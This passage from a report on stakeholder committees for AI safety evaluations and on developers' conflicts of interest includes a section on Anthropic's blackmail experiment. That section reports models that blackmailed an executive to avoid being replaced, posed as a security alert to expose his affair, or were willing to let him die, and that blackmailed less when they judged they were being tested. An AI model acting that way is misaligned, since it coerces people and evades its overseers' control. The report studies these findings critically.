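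Adversarial collaboration works less well for disagreements about values, such as whether a 5% failure rate is tolerable. It also needs two sides with clear predictions, and some of the committee's nine members will be unsure. It therefore suits particular disputes within the committee's work but can't replace the committee.

### The blackmail experiment

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers. The model plays Alex, a fictional company's AI system, which reads the company's emails and can send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions tell it to serve American interests. It then learns from the emails that the company is moving to a more global strategy, that an executive called Kyle will replace it with a different system that day, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1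 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15.

The researchers wanted a scenario that would produce harmful behaviour, so they repeatedly revised the prompts to make it more likely in two Claude models. They also closed off the alternatives by specifying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was unreachable, and Kyle's likely successors shared his views. Anthropic is open about all this. It released the code and acknowledges that models generally preferred ethical options when they had any.

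Summerfield and colleagues accept that the experiment shows models can generate such behaviour, but argue that it reveals little about how often they would in a less contrived situation. They also object to language that attributes intentions to models, and compare a model with an actor who plays a gangster on stage without being one. They complain that research on scheming often lacks control conditions, though they say that not every criticism applies to every paper. That complaint doesn't fit this study well, because Anthropic also tested the models without the threat to the model or the conflict over goals, and none of them blackmailed anyone.

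A committee could first have separated two questions. One is whether a model will ever blackmail somebody when it seems to have no other way to reach its goal. The other is how often an AI assistant in an ordinary office would do it. Anthropic tested the first, but readers can easily mistake the 96% result for an answer to the second. Office workers and IT administrators could have helped write a test for the second question, since they know what turns up in company email and whether anyone would let a program send messages unchecked. Or the committee might have decided that the first question was the right one for an early warning, and asked only that it be stated more clearly.

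At the design stage, the committee could have let Anthropic adjust its prompts as much as it liked, then asked it to run new scenarios written by other people. The 96% comes from 100 runs of one version of one story. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 90% to 98%, but the interval applies only to further runs of that version. It doesn't cover how the result might vary with other offices and executives, which is the kind of uncertainty ISED wants evaluators to report.

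The members might also have questioned what to count. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Kyle's wife about his affair, posing as an automated security alert, instead of threatening him. Anthropic describes this as worrying behaviour separate from blackmail, though an employee might consider it just as harmful. Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified the transcripts with the help of simple text matching, and a committee could have asked how often human graders agreed with its classifications.

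The committee members could have started interpreting the results by looking only at the blackmail rates. Anthropic also ran a version with no assigned goal, in which the replacement system had the same priorities as Alex.

| Model | Threat and conflicting goal | Threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
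| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

If the models blackmailed only because they followed the instruction about American interests too zealously, removing it should have stopped the blackmail. It did in GPT-4.1, and almost did in Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the blackmail fell only slightly in Claude Opus 4. Anthropic emphasises how consistent the behaviour was across developers. A committee that saw the table first might instead have emphasised that different models seemed to need different explanations.

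In another version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic suggests that artificial tests may therefore underestimate the problem. But the question also seems to have changed Claude's behaviour. The published percentages imply an overall blackmail rate between about 16% and 30% with the question, depending on the runs where Claude didn't commit to either answer. Without the question, the rate was at least 86% when Claude faced replacement. A committee might have wanted the report to include both observations.

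A balanced committee might also have noticed that Anthropic attributes the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" despite warning that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

The committee could have published objections like these alongside the study. The critics' paper appeared separately in July 2025, the month after the press covered the experiment, and many people who had read about the blackmail probably never saw it. Journalists did report some of Anthropic's caveats. Fortune (2025) described a more extreme test, in which most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die, and quoted Anthropic's admission that the set-up was "extremely contrived".

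The members could also have asked for less humanlike language. Researchers can test whether describing AI in human terms affects what people believe about it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines this question and reproduces passages from Anthropic's report.

Much was beyond a committee's control. It could not have established how often AI agents blackmail people in real offices, because Anthropic knew of no real cases at the time. It also could not have settled by a vote whether a language model has intentions.

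A committee could also have done harm. Anthropic ran these tests voluntarily, and if each one had needed approval from nine people, the company might have run fewer or kept them private. Members who insisted on realism might have rejected the contrived scenario that revealed the behaviour. It seems better to let researchers explore without a committee, and to bring one in when a developer wants to draw a general conclusion from the results or use them to decide on a release.

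### When the test is secret, technical or urgent

Most adults can judge whether a message is blackmail, but few can judge whether a model's advice would help somebody grow a dangerous virus or break into a power company's network. People who see such advice might also learn something they shouldn't.

One solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted actors such as governments and independent oversight bodies, and developers, who may need to know every weakness to fix it. A stakeholder committee could belong to the middle group if it met the conditions for secure handling. ISED suggests that evaluators explain how they created and checked a sensitive dataset and perhaps provide harmless invented examples, so the committee wouldn't always need the dangerous material itself. For example, if novices completed 12 of 20 laboratory steps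 with the model's help and 7 with a search engine, lay members could discuss whether that difference is acceptable without knowing what the steps are. Someone they trust would still have to check that the evaluators chose the right 20 steps, because lay members couldn't judge that themselves.

**Members with a security clearance** could do this. A clearance is a government's permission to see secret information, usually given after a background check. The check can take months, and people who already have a clearance tend to work for governments or their contractors, so a fully cleared committee might lose the balance that justified it. A compromise would be to clear one member from each of the three groups, who would read everything and tell the other six whether the summary was fair. The six would have to trust them, but that is still better than trusting the developer.

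**Expert briefings** can teach lay members a lot, as they do on deliberative panels, but whoever gives the briefing considerably influences what members worry about. The committee should therefore choose its own experts, and hear from two who disagree if the subject is contested. It could also ask members to explain the main result in their own words before they vote. If the pensioners' representative can't say what the 20% refers to, the experts should explain the result again.

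**Separating values from measurement** is probably the most promising arrangement for dangerous capabilities. Stakeholders would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would measure whether the model exceeds it. The EU has separate bodies for the two groups. Alongside the advisory forum, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to focus on general-purpose AI, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). But the forum doesn't set a level of acceptable risk for the panel to measure against.

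The two tasks are also hard to separate. Suppose the stakeholders decide that a safeguard may fail in at most 1% of attacks. To show this with 95% confidence, specialists need about 300 independent attempts without a single failure, because a safeguard that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of getting through that many attempts without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts. Stakeholders who don't know this may set a limit that is impractical to test. And if it was unclear whether instructions with one missing step count as a failure, the specialists would need to bring the question back to the committee instead of answering it themselves.

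Of these arrangements, only tiered disclosure comes from official guidance for AI evaluators. No AI safety evaluation is known to have used cleared stakeholder members, or to have let a stakeholder committee decide how much risk is acceptable while specialists measure the risk.

Deadlines may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. SecureBio had four business days to assess Astra, and existing advisory bodies work much more slowly. A committee under the US Act must normally announce a meeting at least 15 days in advance, and the EU forum is only required to meet twice a year. Like pensioners who write scenarios in advance, a committee for AI evaluations would have to do most of its work before the model arrived. That work would include writing down what each range of results would mean.

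During the four days, a panel of three members, one from each group, could compare the results with the plan. If the chatbot failed on 1% of the prompts and the limit was 5%, the comparison might take an afternoon. A surprising or borderline result would be much harder to interpret, and three people who are tired and facing a deadline shouldn't be the ones to do it. The plan could require the stricter reading of such results until the full committee has met. A developer that wanted to avoid the delay could send the model earlier.

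## What is the record of stakeholder committees?

The chatbot's committee of nine is hypothetical, but other fields have used committees to handle disputed evidence for decades, and several technology companies have appointed outside boards. The most influential committees controlled part of the evidence or its publication. Most of the AI bodies could only advise, and Google dissolved one before it met.

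### The Health Effects Institute

In the 1970s, American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's research on how vehicle emissions affect health. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" that didn't advance understanding. Talks between the EPA's administrator and the industry's chief executives led to the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit research body that opened in 1980. Daniel Greenbaum was HEI's president when he wrote the paper.

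HEI typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from vehicle and engine companies. These sponsors can suggest research priorities but have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing the studies. Greenbaum (2012), in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, told Congress that the EPA administrator and the industry must both approve the members of HEI's board, which can't include a sponsor's current employees. The board appoints one committee to commission research and another to review the results, without asking the sponsors to approve their members.

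HEI publishes all its results, including those that find no effect, and takes no position on policy. Its board worried that if HEI took positions, people would read its later results as support for them.

These rules prevent either sponsor from packing the board, which is the most practical of the three meanings of balance. They do not reserve seats for people with asthma or others harmed by air pollution.

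### Who rechecked the air-pollution studies

The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A 1995 study used American Cancer Society (ACS) records on 552,138 adults and found a 17% difference in mortality between the most and least polluted of 50 cities. In 1997, the EPA relied partly on these two studies when it set its first limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across.

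Even the EPA expected its limits to cost $6 billion to $8 billion, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012) recounts that protesters from an industry-backed group stood on Capitol Hill in white lab coats, with signs telling Harvard to release the data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, and its researchers also feared that a hostile group would search the files for anything to attack. Both concerns were reasonable, but so was the demand for a check, given the expected cost. In April 1997, Harvard asked HEI to reanalyse the data, and the ACS later made the same request.

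According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the institute's board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the reanalysis. The board excluded anyone affiliated with the two studies, but not everyone who had expressed an opinion on the EPA's limits. Two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this research. The panel then held a competition to choose a team to reanalyse the data, and 13 teams applied. It checked whether the best applicants had advocated on the limits, had close ties to the original researchers, or had helped write the EPA's review of the science. The winning team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, came mostly from Canadian universities.

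Stakeholders sat on a separate nine-member advisory board, which included people from General Motors, Mobil, the United Auto Workers union, the American Lung Association and the EPA. The board advised on the questions and commented on the plan and early progress, but the expert panel made the decisions. HEI also held a workshop for 75 people, including critics of the studies, and presented the plan for public comment. Scientists without a direct stake interpreted and reported the results, and HEI printed the original researchers' comments in the same volume.

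### What Krewski's team found

The team first checked whether the published numbers were right. Auditors compared random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study with the researchers' computer files. They found some mistakes, including programming errors in the ACS study that had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. Putting them back slightly increased the estimated risk. The raw pollution measurements behind the ACS study were no longer available, so the team built a new dataset from EPA records and got essentially the same results.

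The team repeated the original calculations and found mortality differences of 28% for the Six Cities Study (published as 26%) and 18% for the ACS study (published as 17%).

The team then tested whether the association held when they added factors the researchers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, and characteristics of each city, such as income, hospital beds and water hardness. Most of these made little difference, but sulphur dioxide and population change both weakened the link between fine particles and mortality. The link also weakened when the team accounted for neighbouring cities, which tend to have similar air and death rates and so aren't fully independent evidence. In the Six Cities data, accounting for the general decline in fine particles over time substantially reduced the association, but it remained statistically significant. The association was stronger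 among people who hadn't finished high school.

Krewski's team concluded that the extra deaths might be due to more than one component of polluted air. A separate review panel agreed, and added that no single study of this kind can establish cause and effect. The critics were wrong about the quality of the data but partly right that the original analyses were too simple.

### Did opponents accept the result?

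Some of the most committed opponents did not. The columnist Steven Milloy wrote in Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* that using the same method and getting the same result was "hardly a surprise". That is a fair comment on the first half of the project but not the second. He also claimed that including data on exercise had cut the risk estimates by almost 30%, but according to HEI's summary, adding physical activity to the models didn't materially change the findings. He had a better point about the ACS data, which volunteers had collected from friends, family and neighbours without verifying the answers. Auditors can check that a file matches a questionnaire, but they can't check whether somebody told the truth about smoking 20 years earlier.

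The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, claimed in *The Ongoing Clean Air Debate* that the newer research, including the reanalysis, "only reinforced the original doubts". It also complained that the EPA was citing the same research as vindication.

Other critics accepted the process but objected to its secrecy. John Graham, who founded Harvard's centre for risk analysis, welcomed the decision to give HEI the data but wanted everybody to have it. In 2013, Lamar Smith, the chairman of the House Science Committee, subpoenaed the EPA for the data, as Physics Today's *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data* (2013) reported. A letter from the committee cited HEI's reanalysis as a reason to release the data, because it had confirmed that the files used in the calculations contained no confidential information.

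The reanalysis also came too late for the decision that had started the dispute. The EPA issued its limits in July 1997, three years before HEI reported, though HEI had timed the work for the agency's next review. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limits in February 2001, but DieselNet's *EPA ozone and PM2.5 standards upheld by the US Supreme Court* (2001) describes a case about the constitution and compliance costs, so the reanalysis can't have contributed much to the ruling.

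Congress, the EPA and industry had called for a reanalysis, but nobody had to say beforehand which result would change their mind. The parties' written agreement covered access to the data but did not require them to accept the findings. An advance commitment might not have changed Milloy's mind, but it would have made it easier to see who broke their commitment.

HEI itself has survived. Its main programme published eight research reports in the year covered by the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025), and the EPA has awarded money towards its plan for 2025 to 2030, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks government grants. The most likely reason is that both sponsors need research the other will accept, and neither could get that by funding research alone. However, much of the account of how well HEI works comes from its former president, and people remember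 HEI because it lasted, while similar bodies that failed in their first few years would be much harder to find.

### Committees that watch drug trials

A data monitoring committee is a small group, usually of doctors and at least one statistician, that reviews the results of a clinical trial while it is running. The trial's sponsor normally appoints and pays the members, but they must not have a significant stake in the outcome. They can see which patients received the drug and how each group is doing, while the sponsor and the treating doctors usually can't. They recommend whether the trial should continue, change or stop.

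Looking at results early raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers test accumulating data five times and accept a 5% risk each time, the overall risk rises to about 14%. The trial's plan therefore sets stricter thresholds for early looks, and the committee judges the results against them. A developer that tests version after version of a chatbot until one passes has a similar problem, and could also solve it by setting the number of tests and the thresholds in advance.

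These committees have changed major decisions. In 2002, the monitoring board for the Women's Health Initiative, a US government study, recommended stopping a trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women. The increase in breast cancer had crossed a limit set in advance, and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up instead of the planned 8.5.

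A monitoring board can also affect how a company reports its results. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The board overseeing the trial told the company and the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases that AstraZeneca might have used outdated data, and the institute made this objection public within hours. Three days later, AstraZeneca published a figure of 76%. The vaccine clearly worked in either case, so the correction mattered more for trust than for medicine. The board had no right to issue its own press release, but it could report to a government institute that could issue one.

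Monitoring committees resemble the panel that would compare the chatbot's results with a plan during a four-day evaluation. They're much less useful as a model of representation, because most members are chosen for their expertise and don't answer to any group of patients.

### Do patient members change decisions?

Panels that write guidelines for doctors often include patients. For example, NICE, the public body that issues England's national guidelines, appoints at least two lay members to its guideline committees, with the same status as the professionals.

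Some experimental evidence indicates that patients change what such groups decide. *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin et al., 2014) reports a randomised trial in six Canadian communities with 83 patients and 89 health professionals. In some communities, patients and professionals set priorities together, while in others the professionals did so alone. The mixed groups put more emphasis on access to care and on helping patients look after themselves, while the professionals on their own put more on the technical management of individual diseases. Involving patients made the process cost 17% more and take 10% longer, which seem modest increases.

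These groups were choosing priorities, not writing guidelines. Armstrong and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development*, studied work closer to guideline writing. They had two groups prepare questions for the same guideline on brain scans for dementia, and only one group included patient representatives. They found that the representatives affected the topics and outcomes their group chose. Because there was only one group of each kind, the difference could also be due to the particular people in each group. Neither experiment measured whether involving patients improved their health.

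Patients on a panel may lack the knowledge it needs. In *Who should I involve in my research and why?*, Staley, Elliott and colleagues (2021) describe a group that the charity Parkinson's UK assembled to comment on research proposals. Its members varied in age, sex and ethnicity, but all were well enough to travel to a meeting in London. They disliked a device for managing medicines because it was too large to carry around. People with more severe symptoms, who were often stuck at home, had been enthusiastic about it.

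The chatbot's committee could easily make the same mistake. A pensioner who enjoys committee work and reads 60-page test plans may be nothing like the isolated person a swindler would target. The pensioners' association could reduce the problem by asking its representative to consult members who have lost money or rarely leave home. Staley and colleagues also argue that people with experience of the topic can help identify who is missing.

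### Boards appointed by AI companies

Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James, mainly because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and one of the academics withdrew. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it.

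Google seems to have wanted a range of viewpoints, which is a defensible aim, but its staff and the affected groups had no part in choosing the council's members. The council also had no agreed task that might have given people a reason to tolerate a member they disliked, and it never discussed an AI system or an evaluation.

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that lasted longer. Axon set it up in 2018 with outside experts in fields such as policing, law and technology. In 2019, the board publicly recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so for the time being. The board's right to publish its reports probably made them harder for Axon to ignore.

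In 2022, Axon asked its advisory board about a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company was developing such drones to stop school shootings, which went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Axon paused the project as criticism grew, so the dispute had an effect, but nine of the board's 12 members resigned. The board had advised on which products Axon should build and how the police should use them, and had no defined role in testing an AI system.

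OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Its eight members are researchers and clinicians in fields such as mental health and child development. OpenAI said the council would help it define healthy interactions with AI, and that some members had already advised on its parental controls, including the wording of messages to parents whose child might be in distress. Defining what is healthy could influence the framing of a safety evaluation. However, in the announcement OpenAI gave the council no power to approve a test or publish its own interpretation, and said that the company remained responsible for its decisions.

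### The laboratories that never opened

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) had a plan closer to independent evaluation. Its members include hospitals, technology companies, professional societies and advocacy groups, and in late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to test medical AI before hospitals bought it. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the network was to have about 30 labs, together covering the country's regions and populations.

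When about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in October 2024, they were still asking who would pay for the testing, who the customers were, and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. The plan collapsed early in 2025, but CHAI did not announce any change until June.

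Anderson now calls the plan a mistake. He says hospitals turned out to be more interested in monitoring AI systems after installing them, which was already costing one well-funded hospital millions of dollars a year for a handful of models. CHAI moved into monitoring instead, with a group of partner companies. One of them, BeeKeeper AI, kept a small part of the original plan alive by arranging to test heart-failure models on data from two medical schools.

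Politics made CHAI's position worse. Republicans in Congress objected in 2024 that big technology companies had too much influence in it, and two federal officials left its board that July. In October 2025, two senior health officials in the Trump administration accused it of trying to act as a regulator, and Microsoft and Amazon left. But CHAI had dropped the laboratories months before that attack. The unanswered questions about customers and money are a better explanation, although the critics had a point that companies selling AI to hospitals shouldn't control the bodies that test it. (The journalist accepted a job at a healthcare AI company while working on the story, which the article discloses.)

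### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit best known for rating films and games for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in 2026. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that the institute has an annual budget of $20 million from philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation. It plans to red-team AI products that young people use, publish the results as guides for families, and write benchmarks for developers. Its advisers include a former head of AI at Apple, a Stanford computer scientist and two paediatricians.

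The institute has the clearest say over evaluations of the AI bodies described here, because it runs its own. Common Sense Media says the institute is solely responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and that funders have no say in them. Fowler (2026) writes in *Our first priorities* that the advisory board is helping to draft the first safety standards, which will focus on the most severe harms. The advisers therefore have some influence over framing and design. Parents and teenagers could contribute a lot to such standards, but the announcements don't mention any seats for them.

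Funding from AI companies is a concern, given the research on how funding can affect results. Reassuringly, Common Sense Media has criticised its funders' products, rating ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. The harder test will come if a company receives a bad rating shortly before deciding whether to renew its contribution.

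The institute's parent organisation also campaigns, which HEI refuses to do. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced a joint California ballot measure on children's AI safety, which replaced two competing proposals. The measure may well be good for children, but it also means that a body that rates OpenAI's products has been the company's political ally. People who distrust either organisation will find it easy to dismiss the ratings.

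### What gave committees influence

| Body | Who chose the members? | Could it publish? | Who paid? | Did the company have to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | A board acceptable to both sponsors | Yes, all results | EPA and motor industry, about half each | No |
| Drug-trial monitoring committee | Usually the trial's sponsor | Usually not | Usually the trial's sponsor | It had to decide on each recommendation |
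| Google's council | Google | Never met | Google | No |
| Axon's board | Axon | Yes | Axon | Its advice wasn't binding |
| CHAI's laboratories | Never settled | Never opened | Never settled | Never settled |
| OpenAI's council | OpenAI | No such right announced | OpenAI | No such duty announced |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Common Sense Media | Yes | Philanthropists and companies, including AI developers | No |

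Trust in a committee seems to have depended most on **who appointed its members**. HEI could put two known critics on its expert panel because neither the EPA nor the motor industry controlled the choice. Google chose its council alone, so it had to take the blame for every member.

**Publication** gave Axon's board some influence over a company that funded it and could ignore its advice. But publishing is an imprecise way to apply pressure, and the board had few other options by the time most of its members resigned. A monitoring committee has less freedom to speak publicly, but its sponsor knows that regulators may later ask why it ignored a recommendation.

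**Funding** is secure when a sponsor can't easily punish a body for reporting a bad result. HEI's sponsors renew their support every five years, which is long enough for most studies to finish. A body that depends on many small contributors could also survive the loss of one. A company board has neither protection, though Google's council failed long before funding could become a problem.

**A duty to respond** is the weakest part of the record. None of the AI companies is known to have promised a written answer, by a fixed date, to everything its outside advisers recommended. HEI managed without such a promise because the EPA had to review its air pollution limits anyway and needed the evidence. Drug companies listen to monitoring committees partly because they need a regulator's approval to sell the drug. Usually no comparable regulator needs the findings of an AI evaluation committee,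 so a promise from the developer would matter more.

### Slow committees and fast models

The air-pollution reanalysis took 30 researchers three years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Expresses Serious Concerns over EPA Subpoena*. That was slow even for the EPA, and a review that slow would be useless for deciding whether to release a chatbot that the developer will replace in a few months. Cars are an imperfect comparison too because, as Duffy notes, a car may change little once it's on the market, whereas AI models can gain new capabilities, and possibly new risks, every week or month.

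Much of HEI's delay came before any analysis. Harvard offered its data in April 1997, but the parties didn't sign an access agreement until March 1998. They had to settle who owned the files, who could see them and how to protect the participants. An AI committee with only days to assess a model would need a standing access agreement that covers every new model.

Some of the checking would also be much faster for AI evaluations. Auditors had to trace death certificates on microfilm, and some of the original records no longer existed. If the chatbot's developer saves every conversation, an outsider could recalculate the 3% and the 20% in an afternoon. Rerunning the 200 prompts would take longer, but probably not much longer.

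Findings about a method can outlast findings about a particular model, which go out of date quickly. For example, the chatbot's committee could spend six months testing several older models to settle its dispute about long conversations, and evaluators could apply the answer to the next model. They would need to repeat part of the study from time to time, because a new model might behave differently. The developer would also have to keep the old models available, or nobody could check the committee's work.

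Monitoring committees are the better model for the release decision, because they also work from a plan agreed in advance. But a drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a developer can change a chatbot between the test and the release. The committee's agreement would therefore have to specify which changes require another test.

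## How do developers' conflicts of interest affect evaluations?

A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias someone's judgement of a result. The stake may be money, a career, an institution's reputation or a strong belief. Someone with a conflict can still reach the right answer. The chatbot's developer has an obvious conflict because a bad result could delay a product it has spent a lot of money on. Even if the developer never falsifies a number, it can influence what the public learns about the chatbot in at least seven ways.

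| What the developer does | Decision it mainly affects | How it could work for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the question | Framing | It asks whether the chatbot refuses single requests, and nobody tests long conversations |
| Pays the evaluator | Design | It pays for ten tries per prompt but not for a hundred |
| Grants access | Design | It offers the finished product but not the records of earlier failures |
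| Sets the deadline | Design | It allows four days, which is too short for human graders |
| Offers later contracts or jobs | Interpretation | The evaluator hopes to test the next model and calls 20% "moderate" |
| Reviews the draft | Reporting | It asks for a failed example to come out because it is "sensitive" |
| Selects what to publish | Reporting | It publishes the 3% and leaves out the 20% |

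*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states that the leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. Control over what evaluators assess is probably the hardest to notice, because an evaluator can honestly answer a badly chosen question.

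Developers can also influence what evaluations test for by proposing laws. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, with at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Reserving emergency powers for disasters is reasonable, but such a law would also give evaluators a reason to concentrate on those three dangers rather than on harms such as fraud against pensioners.

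Payment can affect a result without anyone asking for a favour. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an evaluator may depend on repeat contracts from one company, own shares in a former employer, or later take a job at a company it has assessed. They cite Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. They don't name an AI evaluator that changed a finding to keep a client, though outsiders would find such a case hard to detect.

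*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help applicants get into its access programme. Researchers who are unsure how companies will react also have a reason to choose less provocative tests, such as attacking a model's text instead of its images. This account is based on informal discussions among the research team and their colleagues, so it can't show how common these problems were.

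*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still lists developers' control over access among the limits on outside scrutiny. More access alone may not solve the problem. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) argues that every assessment method involves a trade-off between access and credibility, and the evaluators OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let into their offices will face the same trade-off.

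### How large is the effect in medicine?

Researchers have measured the effects of funding most thoroughly in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) examined documents written to help doctors or officials interpret such studies. These documents included reports by advisory committees, the closest equivalent to the work of the chatbot's committee.

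Both reviews express the difference as a risk ratio. A ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as the others. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would.

| Favourable to the product | Review | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether it works | Cochrane | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
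| Overall conclusions of studies | Cochrane | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Clinical guidelines | Nejstgaard and colleagues | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | Nejstgaard and colleagues | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | Nejstgaard and colleagues | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | Nejstgaard and colleagues | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four kinds of document | Nejstgaard and colleagues | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

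For each of the four kinds of document, the interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no difference. Only the combined figure's interval excludes 1, and the researchers hadn't planned to combine the four. Still, all four estimates point the same way, so a modest association seems more likely than none. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* is more cautious and describes the real influence of conflicts on guidelines as uncertain.

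**Does sponsorship cause the difference?** The Cochrane reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may pay for large trials only when they already have good reason to expect success, in which case their trials would succeed more often even without bias. Similarly, in 15 of the 21 studies that Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed, the documents might have differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs. The two reviews also share two authors, Lundh and Lisa Bero, so they aren't fully independent.

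Cochrane found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than those of other studies (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). If companies back only promising drugs, that would explain better results, but it doesn't easily explain conclusions that go beyond those results. The finding comes from only six papers, but it suggests that interpretation accounts for some of the difference between sponsored and other studies.

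The usual quality checks didn't reveal the problem. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments, following them up or reporting all the planned outcomes, and they were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment), so any bias probably entered elsewhere. A company could, for instance, run a flawless trial against a rival drug that few doctors still use. Similarly, an inspector who checked only that evaluators had run the 200 prompts correctly would find nothing wrong with the fraud test.

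In *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017), Bero says the review provides "definitive evidence" of bias. That is too strong, since the review rates its evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. It has very little evidence on harms, the subject nearest to AI safety, with only four papers giving a risk ratio of 1.37 and a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93.

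More recent figures are similar. Among the 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference is 12 percentage points, though readers could easily misread the published odds ratio of 2.9 (interval 1.5 to 5.4) as "three times as likely". Highly cited trials are also an unusual sample, because doctors may cite successful drugs more often than failed ones.

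No comparable estimate is known for AI safety evaluations, and there's no good reason to apply the medical estimate of 1.27 to them. Drug companies usually need a regulator's approval, and other researchers can often run another trial of the same drug. The medical evidence supports only the more limited conclusion that careful methods don't rule out a sponsor's influence.

### "Independence by permission"

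In 2020, Facebook, now Meta, let outsiders study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, 17 academics joined the company's own researchers on condition that they could publish whatever they found. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the company did not pay them.

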